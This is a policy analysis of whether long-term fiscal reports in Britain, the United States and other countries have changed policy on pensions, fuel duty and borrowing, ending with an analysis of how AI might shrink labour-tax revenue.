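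The Treasury was also selective with the OBR's figures. It cited a scenario from the 2024 report in which annual productivity growth of 2.5 per cent keeps debt below 100 per cent of GDP for fifty years, but left out the report's baseline, in which debt passes 270 per cent. It also pointed out that Britain is within the range of other large rich economies on a variety of measures. When discussing fiscal rules, Elmendorf warned the Treasury Committee that with many indicators "you can always point to the one you like". A stricter duty could require the Treasury to begin by saying whether it accepts the baseline.

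The OBR doesn't give the Treasury a list of recommendations, which makes it easier for the Treasury to reply selectively. The Climate Change Committee, which advises on Britain's emissions targets, does make recommendations, and the government publishes its plans for responding to them. Readers can compare the two and see which recommendations the government has left out.

No official body in Britain is responsible for assessing the Treasury's replies either. The OBR noted in its 2026 report that the Treasury had responded, but it may not comment on the merits of government policy. In the Netherlands, according to Van Geest, the CPB calculates whether spending is above the agreed ceiling, and a separate body, the State Council, judges whether that is acceptable. A similar arrangement in Britain would let another body criticise the Treasury's replies without drawing the OBR into politics.

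Even a weak duty to respond is useful because it forces the government to put its position in writing, which outsiders can then compare with the evidence. Without the November reply, it would be harder to show that ministers had avoided discussing the triple lock.

### The 2026 report

It is unclear whether the Treasury has formally answered the July 2026 report. It published its previous reply with the Budget, and a new Chancellor, John Healey, presented the next Budget on 28 October 2026. That Budget at least shows how the government is handling the OBR's most urgent finding, which is that the long-term fiscal problem nearly doubles if planned tightening does not happen.

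Healey kept the aim of lower borrowing but postponed some of the effort. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government rejects broad tax rises and uses part of its safety margin to absorb higher interest costs, which it blames on the conflict in the Middle East. It expects to meet its main fiscal rule with £15 billion to spare in 2029-30. Hall-Strutt (2026) reports in *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* that the OBR still expects borrowing to fall to about 2 per cent of GDP in the medium term, but more slowly at first than under earlier plans. The OBR considers the remaining margin small compared with the risks.

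Using a safety margin in an energy crisis is reasonable, and the government says it will rebuild the margin when conditions allow. But Josephs had told the Lords in July that governments had planned to reduce borrowing every year since the pandemic, while borrowing had stayed at around 5 per cent of GDP. The government has promised a 10 Year Plan and another spending review. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the budget in *John Healey’s underwhelming budget punts big decisions into 2027* (2026).

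### The Medicare funding warning

American law has a stronger mechanism for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. A payroll tax pays for most of the programme's hospital care, while patients' premiums and general tax revenue pay for most of the rest. The Medicare Modernization Act of 2003, which added a costly prescription drug benefit, also set up a warning system for the programme's growing use of general revenue.

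In their annual report, the Medicare trustees project whether general revenue will pay for more than 45 per cent of Medicare spending in the current year or any of the next six. If they project this in two consecutive reports, they must issue a "Medicare funding warning". The president then has 15 days after submitting the next budget to propose legislation that would bring the share back down. Congress is supposed to consider the proposal under a faster procedure than usual.

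The trustees issued the first warning in 2007. President George W. Bush responded in February 2008 with a bill that would have charged richer patients more for drug coverage and limited damages in medical malpractice cases. Congress did not pass it. That July, the House of Representatives voted to suspend its special procedure for the rest of the session, and in January 2009 it extended the suspension for another two years.

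More warnings followed every year until 2013 and again every year from 2018 to 2025, for a total of 15. The Obama administration treated the duty to propose legislation as advisory, because the Constitution lets presidents decide what to recommend to Congress. Congress has never passed a law in response to a warning. Ignoring the warning carries no penalty, so it became a routine paragraph in the trustees' report.

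Its threshold was also easy to criticise. The 45 per cent share measures where Medicare's money comes from, not whether the country can afford the programme. Congress designed the drug benefit to rely mainly on general revenue, so the share would tend to rise as that benefit grew. Raising the payroll tax could lower the share without making care any cheaper. Many Democrats saw the trigger as a way to force cuts and felt little obligation to follow it once they controlled Congress.

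Thresholds can also change behaviour in unhelpful ways. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee that when the CPB used arrows instead of decimal figures to show the effects of Dutch parties' election promises, parties realised that a tiny positive number earned them an upward arrow. Any trigger would create the same temptation, because a government just above the threshold can gain more from a small accounting change than from a reform that works slowly.

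### Pension ages tied to life expectancy

A rule can avoid some of this by specifying the change itself. If people live longer and the pension age stays the same, they draw their pensions for more years. Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland have passed laws that link the pension age to life expectancy. Politicians can still change those laws, but they do not have to design and defend a new reform every time life expectancy rises.

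Denmark's government set up a Welfare Commission in 2003. The commission's economists used long-term projections to show how ageing would strain the public finances, and recommended linking the retirement age to life expectancy. Most of the main parties, including the opposition Social Democrats, accepted the link in the Welfare Agreement of 2006, which made it harder for any of them to campaign against it.

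The Danish rule aims for an average of about 14.5 years on a state pension. Every five years, parliament considers whether the latest life expectancy figures require an increase in the pension age, which can rise by at most one year at a time. Any change takes effect about 15 years later, so people have time to plan. Parliament has to vote for each increase, so the rule is not fully automatic. It approved increases in 2015, 2020 and 2025. The 2025 vote, by 81 to 21, raised the pension age to 70 from 2040.

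Political support for the rule has weakened as the retirement age has risen. In 2020 Denmark created a right to retire up to three years early for people who had started work young, after a campaign about workers in physically demanding jobs. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen, a Social Democrat, said in 2024 her party no longer believed the age should keep rising automatically, though in 2025 it supported the increase to 70. The rule had lasted through nearly two decades of elections by then, but its long-term future was in doubt.

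In 2012 the Netherlands passed a law that raised the pension age from 65 in steps and then linked it fully to life expectancy. Politicians had known the size of the problem since 2010, when the CPB estimated that the government would need a permanent budget improvement of about 4.5 per cent of GDP to make its finances sustainable. But they reached a deal only under more immediate pressure, when budget talks collapsed in April 2012 during the euro crisis and several parties quickly agreed on a package to meet the European Union's deficit limit. In 2015 parliament speeded up the pension age increases.

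Trade unions resisted, and in 2019 the government softened the rule as part of a wider agreement on pensions. It froze the pension age for two years and delayed the increase to 67 until 2024. It also weakened the link, so that each extra year of life expectancy now adds eight months to the pension age instead of a full year. These changes gave up some of the savings included in earlier projections. Because a later parliament may weaken an automatic rule, projections of its effect should allow for that risk.

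Finland's employers and unions negotiated the country's pension reform in 2014, and it took effect in 2017. The finance ministry's estimates of the sustainability gap, a measure similar to the European Commission's S2, played a direct part in the talks because the government wanted a reform that would noticeably reduce the gap. The minimum age for an earnings-related pension is rising gradually from 63 to 65. For people born in 1965 or later, it is linked to life expectancy and changes by at most two months from one birth year to the next. These people only start to reach pension age in 2030, so the link has not yet faced the kind of opposition the Danish and Dutch rules have.

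Long-term projections helped in all three countries by showing the size of the problem and how much a rule would save, but they did not produce the reforms alone. Denmark had a cross-party agreement, Finland had a deal between employers and unions, and Dutch politicians were under pressure from a crisis. Unlike the Medicare trigger, the rules also rely on a figure that statisticians publish regularly and governments cannot easily manipulate.

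A serious objection to such rules is that average life expectancy hides large differences. A builder who started work at 17 and has a bad back loses more from a later pension than an office worker who expects to live to 90. Denmark's early pension is meant to address this, but every exemption reduces the savings. A second, democratic objection is that a parliament in 2006 should not settle how long people work in 2040. The Danish votes partly answer this by giving each new parliament a say.

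In Britain, the Pensions Act 2014 instead requires governments to review the state pension age periodically, but does not make them change it. After the first review, in 2017, the government said it would bring the increase to 68 forward to the late 2030s. After the second, in 2023, it put off the decision. In November 2025 the Treasury listed the third review as part of its answer to the OBR.

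## Whether the reports have changed policy

It is fair to credit a long-term fiscal report with changing policy if a government altered a tax or programme in a way that eases a problem its watchdog had described, cited the report as a reason, and was not facing a crisis or pressure from lenders that better explains the change. It also matters how much of the problem the change removes.

This test will miss some influence. A Treasury official who uses a projection to talk a minister out of an expensive promise leaves no public trace. The test can also overstate influence, because ministers like to cite independent reports to support decisions they had already made. Even so, outsiders can check a public decision and the reasons given for it, but not claims of quiet influence.

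### Fuel duty and electric cars

The OBR's warnings about fuel duty come closest to having changed policy. British drivers pay this tax on every litre of petrol and diesel, so electric car owners pay none. In the early 2010s the OBR warned that revenue from motoring taxes would shrink. By July 2025 it called the loss of fuel duty the largest single fiscal cost of net zero, Britain's commitment to stop adding to greenhouse gases in the atmosphere by 2050.

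In November 2025 the government announced an electric vehicle excise duty. From April 2028 drivers will pay 3p a mile for an electric car and 1.5p for a plug-in hybrid, with the mileage checked at the car's annual roadworthiness test, according to PFGL's *Spring Forecast 2026 Snapshot* (2026), a summary by a firm of financial advisers. The duty moved policy in the right direction. HM Treasury justified it by the long-term decline in fuel duty revenue and quoted the OBR's report on that decline.

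Something else may explain the duty better, but this is harder to settle. The Treasury needed money that autumn. The OBR had lowered its productivity forecast, which cut expected tax receipts in 2029-30 by £16 billion, and Britain was paying more to borrow than any other G7 country. The duty starts in April 2028, in time to raise revenue in 2029-30, the year in which the government had to meet its main fiscal rule.

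Those pressures explain why the Chancellor raised taxes, but not why she chose a new tax on electric cars, which her government was encouraging people to buy. The long-term loss of revenue explains that choice much better. But the OBR shares the credit with the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute that called for a reform of motoring taxes in 2019, and the House of Commons Transport Committee, which did so in 2022.

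The new electric vehicle duty replaces only about a quarter of the fuel duty that the government will lose. The OBR projects that receipts affected by net zero, worth 1.6 per cent of GDP in 2030-31, will shrink to 0.5 per cent by 2075-76. Fuel duty accounts for about three-quarters of that fall, or roughly 0.8 per cent of GDP. The new duty would leave a gap of around 0.6 per cent of GDP, which is nearly £20 billion a year in today's economy.

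The low rate is the main reason. A petrol car that does 40 miles to the gallon uses about 0.11 litres a mile. At the present fuel duty of 53p a litre, its driver pays about 6p a mile in duty, twice the new rate for electric cars. The new duty also does not apply to vans and lorries, which now account for a large part of all fuel duty.

Governments have meanwhile been reducing fuel duty revenue themselves. Official forecasts assume that the rate rises with inflation every year, but chancellors cancelled every increase after 2011 and cut the rate by 5p in 2022. The rate is now about half what it would be if it had risen with inflation. The freezes and the cut have so far cost the Treasury far more than electric cars have. The Budget that introduced the electric vehicle duty also extended the 5p cut to the end of August 2026, with a gradual return to the old rate by March 2027. Ministers set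 that timetable before the conflict in the Middle East pushed up the price of oil.

The two decisions differ mainly in how many voters they affect. Only about one British car in twenty is fully electric, so most drivers would not yet pay a tax on electric cars, but nearly all would pay more at once if fuel duty rose. The OBR had warned about both problems, and the government dealt with the one where action would upset fewer people.

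### The triple lock

The triple lock, which raises the state pension by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent, is harder to reconcile with the view that the reports influence policy. Millions of people benefit from it, and it remains in place although the OBR has repeatedly shown how much it costs.

The cost comes from a ratchet. If prices jump one year and wages catch up the next, pensions rise by the higher figure both times. The table compares this with a pension that is protected against inflation each year but only keeps pace with earnings over the two years as a whole.

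| Per cent | Earnings growth | Inflation | Rise under the triple lock | Rise if the pension tracks earnings over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Year 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Both years | 7.1 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 7.1 |

Under the triple lock, the pension is 3 per cent higher relative to earnings after the two years, and nothing later reverses that gain. When the policy began, officials expected pensions to rise only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than earnings, at a cost of £5.2 billion in 2029-30. The OBR reported in 2025 that inflation or the 2.5 per cent minimum had determined the increase in eight of the first 13 years. It now expects the policy to cost £15.5 billion in 2029-30.

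Over fifty years, state pension spending reaches about 9 per cent of GDP in the OBR's 2026 baseline, compared with 7 per cent if pensions rise with earnings. Laura Gardiner of the OBR told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that raising pensions only with prices would save 5.5 per cent of GDP a year by the 2070s, though pensioners would then fall far behind workers. In the IFS explainer *What do you need to know about the triple lock?*, Karjalainen (2026) describes the future cost as high and uncertain. The IFS estimates that it will be between £5 billion and £40 billion a year in 2050.

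For more than a decade these findings had no visible effect. Both main parties kept promising the triple lock, and the Treasury did not mention it in its November 2025 reply to the OBR. IF, a group that campaigns for younger generations, criticised that month's Budget in a press release titled *This Budget failed to confront the fiscal elephant in the room*.

The triple lock policy changed in 2026. The OBR published its new pension projections on 7 July, when Andy Burnham was about to become prime minister. Two days later Rickman (2026), in *Is the state pension triple lock on borrowed time?*, an article for an investment platform, used them to describe the pressure on Burnham to break his party's manifesto promise. On 29 September Burnham told the Labour conference that he would keep the triple lock for the rest of this parliament and alter it from April 2030.

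The new rule keeps part of the old one. Pensions will still rise every year by at least inflation or 2.5 per cent and will hold their value relative to earnings over time, according to *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030 to fund National Care Service* (Self, 2026). If ministers apply that description literally, the rule will work roughly like the last column of the table. *How much will the state pension pay next year?*, from the consumer organisation Which?, reports that the Chancellor confirmed the plan in the October Budget.

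This is a large change in the direction that the OBR's figures support, but it falls short of the test. In Self's account of the speech, Burnham said the change was needed to pay for a National Care Service that would end care charges for older people, and he did not mention the OBR. Britain also had a new prime minister looking for money when borrowing costs were high. The OBR's projections had probably made the triple lock harder to defend, but other economists had also criticised it for years.

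The change may not reduce debt either. If pensions rose with earnings and the government did not spend the savings, the OBR's projection for debt in 2075-76 would fall from 300 to 260 per cent of GDP. But Burnham intends to spend them on social care. He says the new service will be fully funded without borrowing, but in the IFS's response, *New triple lock much improved but not perfect*, Cribb (2026) judges that the savings will not be enough to pay for universal social care. In projecting care spending, the OBR assumes that councils will keep restricting who qualifies for help. A free service would remove some of those limits, though better care might also take some pressure off hospitals.

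The savings will also take years to build up, because the gap between the two rules starts at nothing and widens only when the triple lock would have raised pensions by more than earnings. IF estimated in 2025 that a switch to earnings would save £2.3 billion a year by 2028-29 and £12.4 billion by 2034-35. The change takes effect only after the next general election (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Says He Will Scrap Triple Lock To Fund Social Care*, 2026). Sharon Graham, who leads the trade union Unite, has called scrapping the lock "electoral suicide". If the other parties agree with her, the old rule could return before the new one has saved anything.

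### Plans to borrow less

British governments have long accepted in principle that they should borrow less. The OBR counted nine sets of fiscal rules between 2010 and 2025, and eight included an aim to get some measure of debt falling as a share of GDP. Over the same period, debt rose by 24 per cent of GDP. Each year since the pandemic, governments have planned to cut borrowing to about 2 per cent of GDP within five years, roughly enough to stabilise debt, but borrowing has stayed near 5 per cent.

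Bad luck was partly to blame, as the pandemic and the rise in energy prices hit Britain unusually hard. But the OBR also found that governments cancelled planned tax rises and, more importantly, abandoned planned spending cuts once the emergencies were over. They then loosened the fiscal rules to allow the extra borrowing.

The November 2025 Budget looked like a break with this habit. In its reply to the OBR, HM Treasury quoted the criticism that governments rarely tighten policy after a worse forecast, and presented its own measures as an exception. This is one of the clearest cases of a government using a fiscal report to explain its behaviour, although lenders were also watching the public finances closely.

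The change lasted less than a year. By October 2026 higher interest rates and inflation had added an average of £11 billion a year to expected borrowing. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the new Budget added a further £8 billion in 2026-27 and £4 billion in 2027-28. The Budget's measures reduce borrowing only from 2029-30, by about £7 billion a year, which is less than the £11 billion average increase.

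The government has again chosen to borrow more now and promised to be stricter later. It has a case, since families were facing another jump in energy prices, and HM Treasury cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures showing that Britain reduced its borrowing more than any other G20 country this year. Borrowing is still due to fall to about 2 per cent of GDP, but the same was true in every plan since the pandemic.

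### Eighty-six reports on Social Security

The United States has had longer to act on its reports than any other country. The Social Security trustees have published 86 of them, and CBO has warned about the cost of an ageing population for decades. In 1983 Congress passed the one reform that matches the scale of those warnings.

Congress reformed Social Security in 1983 with only months to spare. In 1977 it had raised payroll taxes and corrected a flaw in the benefit formula, and it expected the programme to be safe for about fifty years. High inflation and weak wage growth used up the reserves within five years. By late 1982 the retirement fund was borrowing from the disability and hospital insurance funds, and officials expected it to run short in July 1983. President Ronald Reagan signed the reform that April.

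The approaching deadline explains why Congress acted, but not everything it did. A bipartisan commission under the economist Alan Greenspan set out to close both the immediate gap and the 75-year gap, which the programme's actuaries put at 1.8 per cent of taxable payroll. The measures the commission agreed on, including a tax on the benefits of better-off pensioners, would close about two-thirds of the 75-year gap. Congress dealt with most of the rest by raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67, in steps that began around 2000. That did nothing to pay the benefits due in July 1983, so legislators would have had little reason to include it without a long-term projection.

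The long-term gap has since come back and, at 4.42 per cent of taxable payroll, is now well over twice as large as it was in 1983. Congress has passed nothing comparable. President George W. Bush campaigned for a reform in 2005 but could not get either chamber to vote on it. In January 2025 a new law raised benefits for some retired public employees, and CBO expected the trust funds to run out about six months sooner as a result.

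A much larger law followed in July 2025. That March, CBO had projected that federal debt would reach 156 per cent of GDP by 2055. Congress then extended the 2017 tax cuts and added new ones, partly paid for by cuts to health programmes. CBO estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The law also reduced the income tax that pensioners pay on their benefits, which goes to the trust funds. Social Security's chief actuary calculated that the retirement fund would therefore run out in late 2032 instead of early 2033.

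Supporters of the law had substantive arguments. If the 2017 tax cuts had expired, most households would have paid more tax from January 2026, and hardly anyone in either party wanted that. But Senate leaders also switched to a baseline in which extending the tax cuts cost nothing. Legislators already knew CBO's figure, so more or better projections would probably not have changed the result.

If Congress behaves as it did in 1983, it will act on the retirement fund in 2031 or 2032, shortly before benefits would automatically be cut. Federal debt as a whole has no such deadline, so the 1983 reform is a poor guide to what might make Congress reduce it.

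### Telling voters

David Miles of the OBR told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that politicians may ignore projections because voters would punish them for acting. A government that raises taxes or cuts services for the sake of the 2050s will face an opposition that calls it incompetent and promises to reverse the measures. Miles said ministers therefore have to be honest with the public about the risks, so that people come to see action as right.

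*Does Information Increase Political Support for Pension Reform?* (Boeri and Tabellini, 2012) reports an experiment with Italian citizens. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group basic facts about how the public pension system worked and what it cost, then compared opinions. Better-informed people were more willing to accept reform. Because the researchers chose the group at random, the difference can't simply reflect that people who follow the news already think differently about pensions.

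Roth, Settele and Wohlfart (2022), in *Beliefs about Public Debt and the Demand for Government Spending*, did something similar in the United States. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, they told half of them how large the federal debt was relative to GDP. Most had underestimated it. Those who learned the true figure became less supportive of government spending, apparently because they worried more about whether the debt was sustainable. The effect was still there four weeks later. Their views on taxes hardly changed.

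Debt can be reduced by higher taxes as well as lower spending, but the Americans in these experiments mostly moved towards favouring lower spending. A watchdog that publicises debt figures may therefore strengthen one side of a political argument without intending to.

Press coverage also matters. In *Making Austerity Popular*, Barnes and Hicks (2018) found that British newspapers covered the deficit very differently between 2010 and 2015, and that their readers' opinions differed accordingly, even among supporters of the same party. In a survey experiment, they showed that people's views on the deficit changed with how it was presented to them. Few voters will read an OBR report, so most of those who hear about one will depend on how newspapers cover it.

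Support for lower debt also weakens when people learn what it would require. In survey experiments in several European countries, Bremer and Bürgisser (2023), in *Do Citizens Care about Government Debt?*, found much more support for lower debt in general than for lower debt that requires spending cuts or tax rises, which is the only kind a real government can offer.

These studies give Miles some support, since facts do shift opinions in the direction he hopes. They provide much less evidence on whether a fifty-year projection could make a reform safe for a politician. Four weeks is short compared with the four or five years between elections. The participants also read the information without an opposition party telling them it was wrong. And Roth and his co-authors told people about present debt, which is easier to grasp and to believe than a projection for 2075. A useful next experiment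 would be to show people the projection, the main ways of dealing with it and a hostile reply from a politician, and ask their opinions again a year later.

### Countries with and without fiscal councils

Another approach is to compare countries. Fiscal councils, such as the OBR and CBO, are independent public bodies that check a government's budget plans. Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, built a data set of these councils for the IMF. They found that simply having a council made little difference, but that countries had stronger budget balances and more accurate forecasts when their councils had features such as legal independence, a role in checking forecasts and fiscal rules, and a strong media presence.

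*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) reports tentative evidence, from a later version of the data, that governments with a council made less optimistic budget forecasts and kept to their fiscal rules more often.

The caution is justified, because countries do not create fiscal councils at random. A country whose voters and politicians already care about debt is more likely to create a strong council, and would probably have borrowed less even without one. The same problem applies to the features that seem to make councils effective, since a government that lets its council criticise it freely may already be more careful with its finances.

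Comparing a country's public finances before and after it founded a fiscal council can also overstate the council's effect. Britain set up the OBR in 2010, just after borrowing had peaked at about 10 per cent of GDP. Borrowing had fallen to about 2 per cent by 2018-19, but the economy was recovering from a financial crisis and the government had been elected on a promise to cut the deficit. Several other countries also founded their councils in the worst years of their public finances, when some improvement was likely anyway.

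European rules partly get around this problem. In the early 2010s the European Union required euro area countries to have independent bodies to monitor their fiscal rules, so some governments acquired a council they might not have chosen. But the requirement arrived during the euro crisis, when lenders and other European governments were pressing the same countries to cut their deficits, which makes the councils' effect hard to separate from that pressure.

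Even a perfect study of this kind would only partly show whether the reports have changed policy, because these studies measure budget balances, forecast errors and compliance with fiscal rules, mostly over a few years. A council could improve all three without affecting pensions or health spending in 2060. When New Zealand's Treasury published its latest long-term statement, its chief executive, Iain Rennie, noted that it had warned for two decades that ageing will strain the budget. The country has still run a structural deficit (one that remains after allowing for the ups and downs of the economy) since 2019/20, according to Inside Government's *Long-term Fiscal Statement published*.

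### Does it take a crisis?

Lord Prentis's question to the OBR in July 2026 implied that governments deal with problems this large only when a crisis forces them to. Tom Josephs partly agreed, telling the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that "unfortunately" many countries have only faced these problems properly in a fiscal crisis. He offered Britain after 1945 as a counter-example, but Prentis replied that it too had followed a crisis, the war. Favourable conditions also accounted for much of the improvement, so the case doesn't show a government responding to a warning.

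Italy fits Prentis's view well. Italian economists had been explaining the cost of pensions for years, and Boeri and Tabellini had shown that information could increase support for reform. In late 2011 lenders demanded interest of more than 7 per cent on Italian government bonds. A new government of technocrats under Mario Monti then raised pension ages sharply within weeks of taking office.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a crisis produces real change, but that what people then do depends on the ideas already available. On this view, a long-term report is useful mainly because it prepares a remedy before the crisis comes. The American reform of 1983 is good evidence for this. Congress had to act because the trust fund was nearly empty, but the 75-year projection led it to do more than find money for the summer. It also raised the retirement age for people who were then about 45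 or younger.

Some reforms did not need a crisis. Denmark tied its pension age to life expectancy in 2006, when its budget was in surplus. In 2002 the British government set up a three-member Pensions Commission under Adair Turner, a former head of the main employers' organisation. The commission used long-term projections to argue that Britain could not have adequate pensions without changing the retirement age or taxes. It recommended a later state pension age, a more generous state pension that rose with earnings, and automatic enrolment of employees in workplace pensions. Parliament adopted the main proposals in 2007 and 2008, and the government acknowledged that it was following the commission.

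This case passes the test more clearly than anything in the OBR's record. The OBR reports that the share of eligible private-sector employees saving in a workplace pension rose from 42 per cent in 2012 to 86 per cent in 2023. The commission had two advantages over the OBR. It could recommend policies, which the OBR cannot legally do, and it could offer people something in return for a later pension.

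The table compares five pension reforms by what prompted them and what happened afterwards.

| Reform | Immediate pressure | What later governments did |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1983 | Retirement fund about to run short | Kept the higher retirement age |
| Denmark, 2006 | None | Kept the rule, with an early pension for some workers |
| Britain, 2007 | None | Brought the increases in pension age forward |
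| Italy, 2011 | Loss of lenders' confidence | Opened new routes to early retirement in 2019 |
| Netherlands, 2012 | Collapse of budget talks in the euro crisis | Slowed the increases in 2019 |

Five cases cannot prove much, and a different selection might show a different pattern. But these cases don't support the claim that only a crisis produces action. They also suggest that reforms last longer when the main parties have agreed on them in advance. The American reform had support from both parties despite the emergency. The Italian and Dutch governments acted under pressure from lenders or European deficit limits, with much less time to build agreement, and later governments reversed some of the savings.

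Prentis could fairly reply that all five reforms concern pensions, which are unusually easy to change gradually. A government can announce a higher pension age today and apply it to people who are now 45, but it cannot do the same with hospital costs. No country in the table made a comparable reform of health spending, although the OBR expects health to add more to British spending than pensions will.

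Britain's experience after 2007 also shows that a new promise can cost more than an earlier reform saves. The Turner commission had recommended raising the state pension in line with earnings, but the government elected in 2010 introduced the triple lock instead. On the OBR's 2025 figures, the planned increases in the pension age from 66 to 69 will save about 1 per cent of GDP a year by the early 2070s, while the triple lock would add 1.6 per cent if it continued.

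## What fiscal reports say about AI and taxes on work

Most of the long-term pressures the OBR describes come from spending. AI could create one on the revenue side, because governments raise much of their money by taxing pay. In the OBR's baseline, income tax and National Insurance (contributions that workers and employers pay on earnings) bring in about 18.5 per cent of GDP, nearly half of all tax. The OBR expects that figure to stay flat for fifty years, partly because it assumes workers keep the same share of national income. In Box 4.1 of its 2026 report, the OBR calculates what would happen if AI reduced workers' share.

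### The calculation in Box 4.1

AI could raise or lower labour's share of national income. When it takes over people's tasks, most of the income from those tasks goes to the AI's owners. When it helps people work faster, both wages and profits rise, so the effect on labour's share is unclear. AI may also create new jobs, which would raise the share. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years about 10 per cent of the British labour force could be exposed to replacement by AI, and AI could assist a further 30 per cent.

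The OBR keeps the share constant in its baseline because history gives some support for this. On a broad measure, labour income has stayed at around 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread. Box 4.1 uses a narrower measure, wages and salaries alone, which make up 40 per cent of GDP.

In the alternative scenario, wages and salaries fall to 20 per cent of GDP by 2075-76, because either many jobs disappear or workers lose bargaining power. GDP is the same as in the baseline, so profits rise by the amount that wages fall. The OBR then applies an effective tax rate (tax paid as a share of income) of 46 per cent to wages and 27 per cent to profits.

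| Per cent of GDP in 2075-76 | Baseline | Lower wage share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Tax on wages, at 46 per cent | 18.4 | 9.2 | −9.2 |
| Tax on the extra profits, at 27 per cent | – | 5.4 | +5.4 |
| **All taxes** | **About 38** | **Under 35** | **−3.8** |

The loss is therefore 20 × (0.46 − 0.27), or 3.8 per cent of GDP, which matches the OBR's "nearly 4 percentage points".

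The OBR places a halving of the wage share at the upper end of the research. After inflation, the economy would grow by 95 per cent over the 45 years from 2030-31 to 2075-76, but workers as a group would earn about the same at the end as at the start. All the growth would go to other kinds of income. Total tax revenue would still rise by about three-quarters in real terms, but by less than the economy.

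The 46 per cent rate may be too high for this purpose. Dividing baseline revenue from income tax and National Insurance by wages and salaries gives almost exactly 46 per cent. If the OBR calculated the rate that way, it includes income tax on pensions, rent and self-employment, which would not disappear along with wages. Narrowing the gap between the two rates by one percentage point reduces the loss by 0.2 per cent of GDP.

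The OBR does not estimate the scenario's effect on debt. If the loss built up evenly and nothing else changed, the debt equation used earlier implies that debt would be about 100 percentage points higher than the baseline's 300 per cent of GDP. The tightening needed from 2031-32 to hold debt at 95 per cent of GDP would rise from 3.8 to about 5.6 per cent of GDP. Halving the wage share would therefore weaken the public finances about as much as the extra cost pressures in health.

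### What the scenario leaves out

The OBR calls the scenario "highly stylised" and lists several things it omits. Some would make the loss larger and others would reduce it.

| Omitted from the scenario | Likely effect on the public finances |
|---|---|
| Companies book AI profits abroad, or in parts of the economy that are hard to tax | Worse |
| Unemployment rises and more people need retraining | Worse |
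| Investment moves to countries that dominate AI, which raises British interest rates | Worse |
| The government introduces new taxes on AI, consumption or wealth | Better |
| AI makes the economy grow faster | Better, if spending does not grow as fast |
| AI makes public services cheaper to run | Better |

Profits booked abroad could have the largest effect. The loss would rise from 3.8 per cent of GDP to 6.5 per cent if half of the extra profits escaped British tax, and to 9.2 per cent if all of them did. Britain is vulnerable to this because most leading AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China.

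Only a little over 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year could offset the loss. GDP would then be about 11 per cent larger in 2075-76, enough for the lower tax share to raise the same amount of money. As with any extra growth, though, that money would be enough only if public spending did not rise with GDP.

Spending would also depend on how workers lost their share. The OBR assumes that pensions and public sector pay broadly follow average earnings, so both would cost less if AI held everyone's wages down. If AI instead eliminated half the jobs and left the remaining workers well paid, the government would not make that saving and would have millions more people to support.

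### American estimates with faster growth

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) combines the shift towards profits with faster growth in the United States. In its most extreme scenario, total factor productivity grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office expects. After thirty years, GDP is about 35 per cent higher, unemployment is 2 percentage points higher, and the share of adults in the labour force is 4 percentage points lower. All the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

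Federal debt ends up at roughly 126 per cent of GDP, 49 percentage points below the 175 per cent in CBO's projection. If the same growth benefited both workers and owners of capital within the richest fifth, debt would be 94 points lower than projected, and below its present level. The shift from labour to capital therefore eliminates nearly half of the potential reduction in debt.

The result depends on the tax rates. Dynan and colleagues use an average rate of 25.9 per cent for the richest fifth, and 15 per cent for the additional capital income. They get the 15 per cent by assuming that half of this income comes from new investments, on which the government collects about 10 per cent, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, on which it collects 28 per cent. This averages 19 per cent, from which they subtract 4 percentage points for tax evasion.

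Even the smaller improvement may not happen. In a milder scenario, with half as much extra growth and the gains spread evenly, debt falls by 39 per cent of GDP. About 30 points of that come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from revenue rising as a share of GDP. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has generally kept revenue and most smaller programmes roughly stable relative to GDP, so the gain could be partly "illusory".

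Other American studies also find that a shift towards profits would reduce the benefit of an AI boom. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit by about 5 per cent of GDP by 2036. Factors including lower taxes on capital, higher interest rates, longer lives and support for displaced workers could cancel more than half of that reduction. The Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar conclusion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

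CBO has published less on the subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, from December 2024, describes how AI could affect the federal budget but treats even the direction of the effect as uncertain. In its February 2026 outlook, CBO (2026) expects generative AI to speed up productivity growth. Dynan and colleagues report that CBO's assumption adds 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in most of the private sector over the next decade. CBO has not published its assumption for later years, although its debt projection runs to 2056. Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI will affect taxes and spending.

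### Who loses work, and who sets the price of AI?

The loss of revenue also depends on whose jobs AI replaces. Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a summary of research at RAND, an American research organisation. Over the next 15 years, AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and other highly paid workers hit hardest. These workers pay higher tax rates than most, so the government loses more revenue when AI displaces an hour of their work than when it displaces an average hour.

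According to the RAND researchers, the size of the loss depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices. With monopoly prices, much of the benefit of AI appears as company profits, which a government can at least try to tax. Competition would instead pass the benefit to consumers through lower prices, which would make people better off without giving anyone income to tax.

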